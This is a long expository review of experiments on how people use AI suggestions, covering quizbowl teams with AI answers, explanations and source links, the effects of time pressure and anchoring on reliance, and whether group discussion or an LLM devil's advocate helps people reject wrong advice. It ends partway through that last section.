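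GPT-4o's ratings for understanding of the question and coherence best predicted whether the AI was right, with 76% and 72% accuracy. Quotation marks (70%), similarity in meaning to the question (66%) and words shared with it (63%) best predicted the teams' choices. Citing specific clues from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both. Gor and colleagues conclude that players relied on surface features and overlooked better signs of quality.

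The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because their baselines differ. The AI systems were right 59.4% of the time on average, so predicting that every answer was right would score about 59%. When a team chooses between two explanations, guessing scores 50%. Quotation marks therefore improved on guessing by about 20 points, and understanding of the question improved on it by about 17.

The tests also made different comparisons. To predict whether an AI was right, Gor and colleagues pooled answers to all the questions, so a feature could do well just by separating easy questions from hard ones. The teams always chose between two explanations for the same question, and on an easy question both may show good understanding, which doesn't help in choosing between them. This may be why GPT-4o's ratings hardly predicted the teams' choices. When the two systems disagreed and the players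 lacked the answer, teams picked the right system 83.3% of the time, so ratings that separated right from wrong suggestions on the same question should have predicted those choices fairly well.

GPT-4o may also have been able to answer many of the questions itself. An explanation that leads to the right answer is likely to look as if it shows understanding, so the rating may partly measure whether the answer matched GPT-4o's own. Players who did not know the answer could not have made that comparison.

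The results also do not show that quotation marks persuaded anyone. Players may have chosen the right answer because they recognised it, while the better AI systems happened to quote more. The same doubt applies to the finding that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. With 57 features and two outcomes, about six of the 114 tests would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance even if no feature mattered.

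Randomising the explanations would separate these possibilities. On the boron and fluorine question, the software could show every team Magicarp's answer, nitrogen, with the same confidence score and reasoning, but include a quotation from the question for only a random half of the teams. Any difference in how often teams adopted nitrogen would come from the quotation or from chance. The researchers would need to do the same with wrong suggestions such as carbon, because a feature that makes every suggestion more persuasive does not help teams choose between right and wrong ones. The two AI systems disagreed on about 800 decisions in the tournaments. If a random half of that many decisions included quotations, the difference in adoption rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 12 points.

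### The 2019 quizbowl experiment

An earlier quizbowl experiment did randomise what players saw. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, asked people to answer 160 new tossups with a computer as a teammate. The computer used a search engine to find the Wikipedia page or old quizbowl question that most closely matched the tossup, and guessed the subject of that match. It updated its guess every four words. The player decided when to buzz and what to answer.

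The screen could show three kinds of help:

- **Guesses** were the computer's top ten answers, with scores for how well each matched. On one question, the Congo River scored 0.1987 and the Zambezi 0.1121. These scores were not probabilities, but a wide gap between the top two usually meant a good guess.
- **Evidence** was a set of short passages from the texts that best matched the question.
- **Highlights** marked the words in the question that had produced the match. If the evidence was also on screen, they marked the same words there.

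Each of the three kinds of help could be on or off, which made eight combinations, including no help. The software picked one at random for each player on each question, so a difference in results between combinations was evidence that the display itself had an effect.

Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 quizbowl enthusiasts and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They removed people who had answered very few questions, which left 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. The experts competed against one another, while each novice played without opponents, so some of the differences between the groups may be due to competition.

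Experts' accuracy improved most with highlights, and novices' with evidence. Showing both together helped experts more than the sum of their separate effects. This was not true for novices, perhaps because they had too much to read. Feng and Boyd-Graber point out that highlights appear in the question itself, while players must look away from it to read the evidence.

Novices buzzed much later than experts without help, but at about the same point with it, though less accurately than experts. They trusted the computer too much early in the question, when its guesses were based on only a few hard clues, and they were worse than experts at telling its good guesses from its bad ones. Experts did not buzz significantly more aggressively with help, but they got more answers right early on.

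A question about Henry David Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience* shows how evidence could help. The question mentioned an author who had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican–American War, and the evidence described Thoreau doing that. Eight of the 12 experts who answered were right. Three of these eight had the evidence and answered before the question was half over. None of the experts without it gave a right answer until 72% of the way through.

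On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but three experts who saw highlights and evidence gave other answers. The question described a book with a preface by Andreas Osiander. According to the evidence, the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This supports the guess, because Osiander wrote that preface. In a hurry, the players may have taken the word "not" as a sign that the guess was wrong.

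Feng and Boyd-Graber did not track players' eyes, so they could not tell whether players who did better with a display had used it. The layout also changed from question to question, which may have confused players and made the displays look less useful than they could be.

### Checking an answer against the clock

The Thoreau evidence worked because players could check it against the question. Fok and Weld consider an explanation useful if it allows this kind of check. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer may fail this test. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it, a reader still has to weigh those phrases against the rest of the review. But if it answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence with that fact in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone.

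Most explanations fall somewhere in between. Some can expose a mistake but not establish the right answer. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Likewise, a player who spotted RodeRunner's arithmetic error on the nitrogen question would still have to work out the right answer. An AI can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, so a player who checks the explanation may reject that answer.

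Fok and Weld treat checking as a cost that a good explanation lowers. A time limit adds a further condition, because an explanation that takes ten seconds to check is no use to a team with five. Suppose a team checks suggestions perfectly when it has time and follows the AI the rest of the time. If *c* is the share of questions that only the people get right and *q* is the share of suggestions they have time to check,

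gain over the AI alone = *c* × *q*.

If *c* is 10%, a team that can check 80% of suggestions beats the AI by 8 percentage points. If a shorter time limit cuts the share it can check to 20%, the gain falls to 2 points. The explanations are still just as checkable, but the team has time to use fewer of them.

The 2026 quizbowl rules allow five seconds for discussing the AI answers, in which someone who reads four words a second can read 20 words. The long trivia explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had a median of 95 words, which would take about 24 seconds to read. An explanation is therefore useful to a quizbowl team only if it is very short and gives facts that the players can check against the question or their own knowledge, such as the atomic numbers of boron and fluorine.

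The 2019 results partly support this reasoning. Experts, who were racing opponents, benefited most from highlights, the quickest kind of help to take in. But Feng and Boyd-Graber's main analysis compares players who had different kinds of help. It does not test whether a player and the computer together beat the computer alone, so it supports Fok and Weld's argument less than their listing it as a success suggests.

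Without a time limit, people can take longer to answer more reliably. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether difficult claims were true, with 16 people in each of five groups. The table shows three of the groups.

| Help | Accuracy | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
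| None | 59% | 49% | not given here |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 73% | 54% | 2.53 |

The second column of accuracy figures covers the same claims for all three groups, although only one group saw the explanations. People with explanations were as accurate overall as people with passages and took less than half the time, but they did much worse when the explanation was wrong. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people with explanations would have done slightly better by always copying it. Many said they found an explanation convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Quizbowl players can more easily judge a quotation from the question, because they have just heard the question.

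### Sources that few people open

Links to sources let people check an answer, but checking takes time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. An AI system answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column below shows people's calculated accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time and they reacted to it in the same way.

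| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall, AI right 50% of the time | Overall, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. People were most accurate overall in the experiment when they saw only sources, but with a more accurate AI, showing both sources and explanations would work best because there would be fewer wrong answers to catch. In the last column, people would still score below the 80% they could get by copying the AI.

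Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, which is roughly half. People could check this without opening a link, but they still agreed with the AI 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

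Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened one and 1.08 minutes when they did not. When the AI was wrong, most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, even though the source was accurate and they had no deadline. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not open one. Participants chose when to open a source, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

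Links can also raise trust even when they are useless for checking an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Answers with relevant citations were trusted more than those with random ones. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and they tended to give the answers they checked lower trust ratings. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious after checking. Li and Aral found that links increased trust in AI search results by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid.

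Checking other sources does not always correct a mistaken belief. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

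## What time pressure does to reliance on AI

The organisers of the 2025 quizbowl tournaments did not vary the time limits, so their data can't show how time pressure changes people's use of AI. That evidence comes from other experiments, which tested people working alone, mostly on puzzles and estimates.

With less time, people relied on AI more in some experiments, and less or about as much in others. One reason for the difference is that some people saw the AI's answer from the beginning, while others had already settled on their own answer before seeing it.

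### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People making a judgment often start from the first number they encounter, the anchor, and adjust away from it. They tend to stop adjusting too early, so their final judgment stays too close to the anchor, even when the anchor is irrelevant.

Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry should stop adjusting even earlier. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, applied this idea to AI advice, treating time as the resource that lets people move away from an AI's answer. They also cite a model by Falk Lieder and colleagues in which stopping early is a reasonable trade of accuracy for time.

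The effect of a deadline should then depend on which answer comes first. Suppose an AI dates an event to 1920, and a person would guess 1900 from memory. With enough time, the person would weigh the two equally and settle on 1910. If time runs out halfway through the adjustment, the person would answer 1915 after starting from the AI's date, or 1905 after starting from their own.

| Starting point | Answer with enough time | Answer when stopped halfway | Weight on the AI when stopped halfway |
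|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's suggestion (1920) | 1910 | 1915 | 0.75 |
| The person's own answer (1900) | 1910 | 1905 | 0.25 |

More generally, let *w* be the weight the person would give the AI with enough time, and *k* the share of the adjustment they complete. Then

weight on the AI, suggestion first = 1 − *k* × (1 − *w*)

weight on the AI, own answer first = *k* × *w*.

A shorter deadline lowers *k*, which raises reliance on the AI when its suggestion comes first and lowers reliance when the person answers first. A team can't settle on a midpoint between two quiz answers, but when hurried it can still stick with the one it started from. For example, a player who sees RodeRunner's "carbon" first may not have time to find the arithmetic error, and a player who has already said carbon may not have time to see why Magicarp's "nitrogen" is better.

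Deadlines also make people's own answers worse, which is a reason to trust the AI more, whether they see its suggestion before or after answering. But deadlines leave less time to read what the AI has written, which may lead people to ignore it.

### When the suggestion comes first

Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict students' performance and showed them an AI system's prediction at the start. People with more time moved further from the AI's wrong predictions, as anchoring implies.

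In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested both orders. Their participants played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules for working out which of five medicines would treat those symptoms. Sometimes two medicines were correct, but one accounted for more symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct but inferior one and 0 for a wrong one.

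The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70.

It also named an intermediate symptom that had led to its recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

One group had no AI, another saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after answering. A fourth group got a random mixture of these arrangements. Participants under time pressure saw a 60-second timer for each puzzle, and those who answered before seeing the recommendation got another 20 seconds to reconsider. The timer turned red at zero and kept counting into negative numbers, but people could still answer.

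In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with no timers. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people ended up agreeing with, regardless of what they would have answered alone.

| Group | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer |
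|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Suggestion first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (*p* = 0.008) in the group that saw the AI's suggestion first. With the timer running, this group also over-relied more than the group that answered before seeing the suggestion, and finished faster. Without a timer, the two groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance or speed. Yet the three groups with AI had similar scores, with or without the timer.

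The extra over-reliance lowered scores only slightly because it affected few puzzles. 40% of recommendations were flawed, so an 18-percentage-point rise in over-reliance means about seven more flawed answers per 100 puzzles. Half of the flawed recommendations still earned half a point, and on some puzzles a hurried person would have been wrong anyway.

The experiment is less conclusive about the order of answers. Over-reliance rose by 8 points in the group that answered first, compared with 18 in the other group. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9, so pressure may have had the same effect in both groups. Reliance also did not fall in the group that answered first, although anchoring on their own answers would suggest that it should. But this group also gave their first answers under time pressure, and a worse first answer is more likely to match a wrong recommendation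 by accident.

### Habits that outlast the timer

Swaroop and colleagues had not detected the effect in an earlier experiment with 159 people. Each person completed four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without a timer. When the AI's suggestion came first, over-reliance was 51% without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

Alternating timed and untimed blocks probably caused this. People who began without a timer sped up when one appeared and stayed fast after it had gone, so their later untimed blocks no longer showed how people behave without time pressure. People who saw the suggestion first took 48 seconds over an untimed puzzle in this experiment, compared with 76 seconds in the larger experiment. People without AI scored about the same with a timer as without (0.59 and 0.58), whereas in the larger experiment the timer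 lowered scores without AI by 15 points.

Practice may also have made people faster, and a five-minute block may feel rushed even without a timer on each puzzle. Still, the habit of answering quickly matters when testing quizbowl teams, because experienced players have spent years answering within a few seconds. Giving them a minute for one round might change little.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

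*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that experts also gave AI more weight under time pressure. Twenty-eight people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with an AI system's figure on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the rest.

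The experts had given their own estimates first, but after two weeks they probably remembered few of them. In the second round, the AI's figure was therefore the likelier anchor, and a deadline should have raised its influence. Rosbach and colleagues measured that influence with a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|).

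The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. The average weight was 0.48 without the deadline and 0.54 with it (*p* = 0.017).

This measure can rise without any increase in the AI's influence, because it counts any change in an estimate, whether toward the AI's answer or away from it. If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert then says 20%, the weight is 20 / (20 + 40) = 0.33, even though the expert moved away from the AI's answer. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one round to the next, which would raise the measure.

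A statistical model that does take direction into account gave a similar result. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Less reliable first estimates could also have contributed to this shift. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives weights of 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently for the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the result.

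The extra reliance may have been reasonable. Without AI, the experts' average error was 13.6 percentage points when they had no deadline and 15.3 when they had ten seconds. The best weight to give the AI's advice depends on the variances of the experts' errors and the AI's. If the AI's typical error were also 13.6 points and unrelated to the experts', that weight would be 0.50 without the deadline and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues observed an increase of about that size.

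Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often an expert's estimate started on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and ended up on the wrong side, as the AI's did. This happened in 19 of 280 cases without the deadline and 19 of 280 with it. The average error in those cases was 19 percentage points without the deadline and 28 with it, and they conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe. With 19 cases in each condition, however, this difference could easily be due to chance.

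### When people answer first

A quizbowl team in 2025 could run short of time before its first answer or after the AI suggestions appeared. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. Their participants solved spatial puzzles and estimated how many objects they saw, then reconsidered their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion.

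People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to reconsider their first answer, which fits the idea that they anchor on that answer. The time allowed before the first answer had no consistent effect across tasks. Cao and colleagues found that people generally stuck to their initial responses, even though a rushed first answer is a good reason to listen to advice.

A deadline can also make people worse at choosing when to follow an AI, without changing how often they follow it overall. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. The AI was right on half of the reviews. In the timed condition, people earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

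Some participants also saw an explanation from ChatGPT, which Haduong and Smith had asked to justify whatever verdict the AI system gave. Without added time pressure, these explanations still improved both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Time pressure significantly lowered both measures in this group, cancelling out the benefit. People switched less often when they were wrong and the AI was right, and more often when they were right and the AI was wrong.

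Both measures fell under stress, which suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith write that stress lowered both measures by making people rely more on the AI. But someone who simply follows an AI more often also accepts more of its correct advice, which should raise relative AI reliance. One participant did report going along with the AI on timed reviews, but the averages do not show that most people did.

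The participants also rushed more than they needed to, apparently because they feared running out of time. They took about 20 seconds per review under the time limit, compared with about 30 in the other conditions. Most could have kept to their usual pace and still met the deadline, or come close.

### Clinicians who decided before the AI did

Emergency clinicians make decisions while information is still arriving. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 doctors and other clinicians 12 simulations based on real cases of injured children. A recorded report described each patient, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

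In some cases, a screen summarised the information as it came in. In others, the screen also gave recommendations at the end of the report, and three quarters of these recommendations were right. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone made no significant difference.

The recommendations may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy. Many clinicians settled on their final answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendations appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases where recommendations came later, compared with 55% with the summary alone and 56% without AI, so the recommendations cannot have caused this difference.

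In about a third of the decisions for which the software had a recommendation ready, the clinician moved on before it appeared. Clinicians who did see one rarely changed their minds. Based on the published counts, they switched from a wrong choice after a correct recommendation in 15 of 66 cases (23%), and from a right choice after a wrong recommendation in 2 of 31 (6%). By comparison, the quizbowl teams almost always adopted correct AI answers.

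The clinicians may have switched so rarely because they anchored on an early answer, and some said they distrusted a system whose training they knew nothing about. Every case had a time limit, so the experiment can't isolate the limit's effect. That effect may have been small, since clinicians ran out of time on only 8 of 816 decisions.

### When people have to ask for the suggestion

In the experiments so far, the AI's answer appeared automatically. With a chatbot, people have to decide whether asking is worth the time. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this situation in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using three experiments with a total of 1,372 people.

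The participants answered seven questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each question, Shaw and Nave randomly chose whether hidden instructions would make the chatbot give the right answer or the tempting wrong one, in either case with a short explanation.

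In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which had no time limit, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they opened it on only about half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

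In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per question and 257 had no time limit. As a baseline, everyone answered one question without the chatbot. The table separates people who used the chatbot at least twice from those who used it once or never.

| | Right, no limit | Right, 30 seconds | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on the question without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | −14.3 |
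| People who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% | −17.5 |
| Regular users, chatbot correct | 80.0% | 71.3% | −8.7 |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% | −8.3 |

The time limit lowered accuracy in every condition but did not make people defer to the chatbot more. They consulted it on 49.9% of questions with the limit and 53.9% without it. Among those who consulted it, the share who followed a correct answer fell from 80.3% to 67.4% under the limit, and the share who followed a wrong one fell from 74.6% to 72.3%. Some of this decline may come from people who opened the chat and then ran out of time, since Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong. For regular users, the gap in accuracy between having a correct chatbot and a wrong one was almost the same with the limit (59.2 points) as without it (59.6).

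A later analysis of all three experiments seems to show the opposite. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender on questions where people had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). But that ratio compares people who followed the wrong answer only with people who rejected it and got the question right, leaving out those who rejected it and were still wrong.

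| What people did with a wrong chatbot answer | Usual conditions | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered wrongly | about 6% | 14% |

These shares are calculated from the published changes. Surrender rose by only about four points. The odds ratio is large mainly because people who resisted the chatbot under pressure were less likely to find the right answer themselves.

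The third experiment had no time limit. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while participants without these rewards and feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart.

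Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so either could have caused the improvement. People in this condition also did much better without a chatbot (64.2% instead of 42.4%), which suggests that they simply worked harder. Quizbowl resembles this condition more than the others, because teams play for points and find out whether each answer was right. This may partly explain why the teams gave up so few right answers. But nobody in these experiments had both feedback and a deadline, so we can't tell from them whether money and feedback still help when people have no time to work harder.

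### When relying more is the right response

Over-reliance rates cover only cases where the AI was wrong, so a rise in over-reliance under time pressure doesn't by itself show that people chose badly. If a deadline makes people's own answers worse but doesn't affect the AI's, the AI is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's, and suppose that their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right,

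chance that it is the AI = *a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a person is right 66% of the time without a deadline and 51% with one, as in the scores from the alien puzzles. When the two disagree, the AI is right 55% of the time without a deadline and 69% with one. A person with no other clue should follow the AI in both cases, but ignoring it lowers accuracy much more under time pressure.

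Shaw and Nave's results suggest the same. If regular users reacted to any chatbot as they did to this one, their accuracy without a time limit would rise linearly from 20.4% with a chatbot that was always wrong to 80.0% with one that was always right. They would match the 46.9% that people managed alone if the chatbot were right about 44% of the time. With the 30-second limit, this break-even point falls to about 35%. These figures are rough, because regular users were self-selected and may have been worse than others at answering alone.

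Saving time can be a benefit in itself. At the speeds in the alien experiment, a person under pressure who saw the suggestion first would score about 22 points in 20 minutes, compared with 17 for someone who answered first. Someone who copied every recommendation within ten seconds would score 84. For a person trying to get through as many questions as possible, checking the AI's work was a poor use of time. Saving time has no such benefit on a quizbowl bonus under ACF rules, because unused seconds are lost.

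The best time to show the AI's suggestion also seems to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who did so less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who over-relied more scored about 55% when the suggestion came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about as well either way and were faster with the suggestion first. Swaroop and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and found it while exploring their data. Over-reliance may also have partly reflected weak puzzle-solving, since people who can work out the right medicine rarely agree with a wrong one.

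On longer tasks, the best time to bring in an AI can change with the deadline. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi and colleagues (2026) had people write an argumentative essay from a set of documents. Pilot participants had needed about 20 minutes, so the researchers allowed either 10 or 30, as Fu explains in a University of Chicago account. People with 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had AI from the start. With 30 minutes, those who began alone did better, though this was only a trend. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but helped those who had AI from the start much less.

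Time pressure gives people less reason to rely on AI when it does not make their own answers worse. A quizbowl player who knows a painter's name usually recalls it at once and would gain little from another 20 seconds, but a player who has to work out which element lies midway between boron and fluorine may need that time. A team under time pressure should therefore become more willing to accept AI suggestions on questions it has to work out, but not on those it answered instantly from memory.

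With less time to consider the suggestions, confident quizbowl teams would probably have kept more of their first answers, right and wrong, because of anchoring. Teams without an answer might have taken whichever suggestion they read first. Less time to confer beforehand would have left more teams without an answer.

To test these predictions, the organisers would have to vary the two limits separately. If each team played with both long and short limits, it might keep its hurried habits in the slower rounds, as the alien doctors did. Giving each team a single limit for the whole tournament would avoid this, but would require far more than nine teams.

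## Whether group discussion guards against bad advice

Most of the experiments on time pressure tested people working alone, but a quizbowl team confers before it answers. Discussion could make a team better or worse at rejecting wrong suggestions. Three players have more chances than one to notice a mistake, but players who disagree may accept the AI's answer to end the argument, or leave the decision to whoever sounds most confident.

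### When one player is enough

Suppose each player has a chance *p* of noticing that a suggestion is wrong, and that players notice independently. In a team of three,

chance that at least one player notices = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

chance that at least two players notice = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first formula gives the team's chance of rejecting the suggestion if one player who notices the error can always convince the others. The second gives that chance if the team decides by majority.

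| One player's chance of noticing | Team rejects it, one player is enough | Team rejects it, majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 22% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 70% | 97% | 78% |

If most players would miss the mistake, a team that goes by majority does worse than one player alone.

A player who spots a mistake can convince teammates more easily if they can check it, as with RodeRunner's arithmetic error, than if the answer only sounds wrong.

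Discussion can also make a team reject good advice. If three players each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a right suggestion, a team that always gives way to an objector will reject 27% of right suggestions. Discussion therefore protects a team only if players accept sound objections more often than mistaken ones.

### Groups and individuals with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023) is the most direct comparison. In it, Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. They practised on eight cases and learned the outcomes, then judged six more without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct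 prediction.

Ninety-three participants worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. Group members talked in a chat window and had to agree on a prediction before moving on. Every group was meant to have three members, but dropouts left 43 groups with two.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

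Groups agreed with the AI significantly more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Individuals agreed with right predictions 10 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, and groups 8 points more often, so there is no sign that discussion helped people tell good advice from bad. The AI was right in 57% of cases, so a group could have done about as well by always copying it.

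Groups' greater reliance on the AI made little difference to accuracy because the AI was wrong almost as often as it was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 80% of the time, individuals would be right on 60% of cases and groups on 67%. Discussion would then improve accuracy, even though groups would still accept more of the wrong advice than individuals would.

Participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, so the 68% includes wrong predictions that groups would have made anyway. Chiang and colleagues also had no groups without AI, so they couldn't test whether discussion would have brought people's judgments closer to the AI's even if nobody had seen its predictions.

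Groups and individuals differed significantly on only one of seven fairness measures, the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on white ones, while for groups the gap was under 2 points. Discussion may have filtered out some errors of this kind.

### Discussion or a tiebreaker

In the chat logs, some groups began with the AI's prediction, some members cited it to support their own view, and others used it to settle a disagreement. One person wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

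Breaking ties in this way could account for most of the extra reliance. This assumes that each group member judges a case as the individuals did, agreeing with the AI 63% of the time when it is right and 53% when it is wrong. It also assumes that groups of three go by majority and that pairs follow the AI when their members disagree.

| | Agree when AI is right | Agree when AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
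| Groups of three, by majority | 69% | 54% |
| Pairs, with the AI breaking ties | 86% | 78% |
| Expected average for the 92 groups | 77% | 65% |
| Actual average | 76% | 68% |

The expected average is close to the actual one, even though the calculation assumes that nobody persuades anyone else. The calculation probably overstates the effect of ties, because two people looking at the same facts will disagree less often than it assumes, so some pressure to agree may also have contributed. If ties were the main cause, most of the extra reliance should have come from the pairs, and the researchers could check this in their data.

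Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups follow the AI when everyone has a weak opinion, and reject its prediction when one member strongly disagrees. In one chat, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others gave way. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale), but not significantly more confident when they were wrong to overrule it.

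Groups with more varied views relied on the AI less. In 13 groups, members had shown opposing views before the group stage about how a defendant's race or the seriousness of the charge affected the risk of reoffending. These groups agreed with the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups, but they were no more accurate. This evidence is weak because there were only 13 such groups.

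All of these people were anonymous strangers with little knowledge of the task. Professionals who know one another may discuss advice better. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with an algorithm in child protection, suggests that making decisions in teams may have contributed to the algorithm's success. However, the researchers could not compare teams with individuals.

### A language model that argues back

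A group can try to protect itself from hasty agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view. According to *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), the advocate's arguments lack authenticity, and the group may become less accepting of the advocate. A language model could take over the role so that no member has to play it.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups. Groups again predicted reoffending, but this time members recorded their own predictions before seeing the AI's. They then discussed the case and made final predictions, and the majority's prediction became the group's.

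Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI system's prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. In the interactive version, GPT-3.5 first checked whether a member's message analysed the case, then whether it supported the view GPT-3.5 was arguing against. If both were true, it wrote a sentence or two challenging the member's reasoning.

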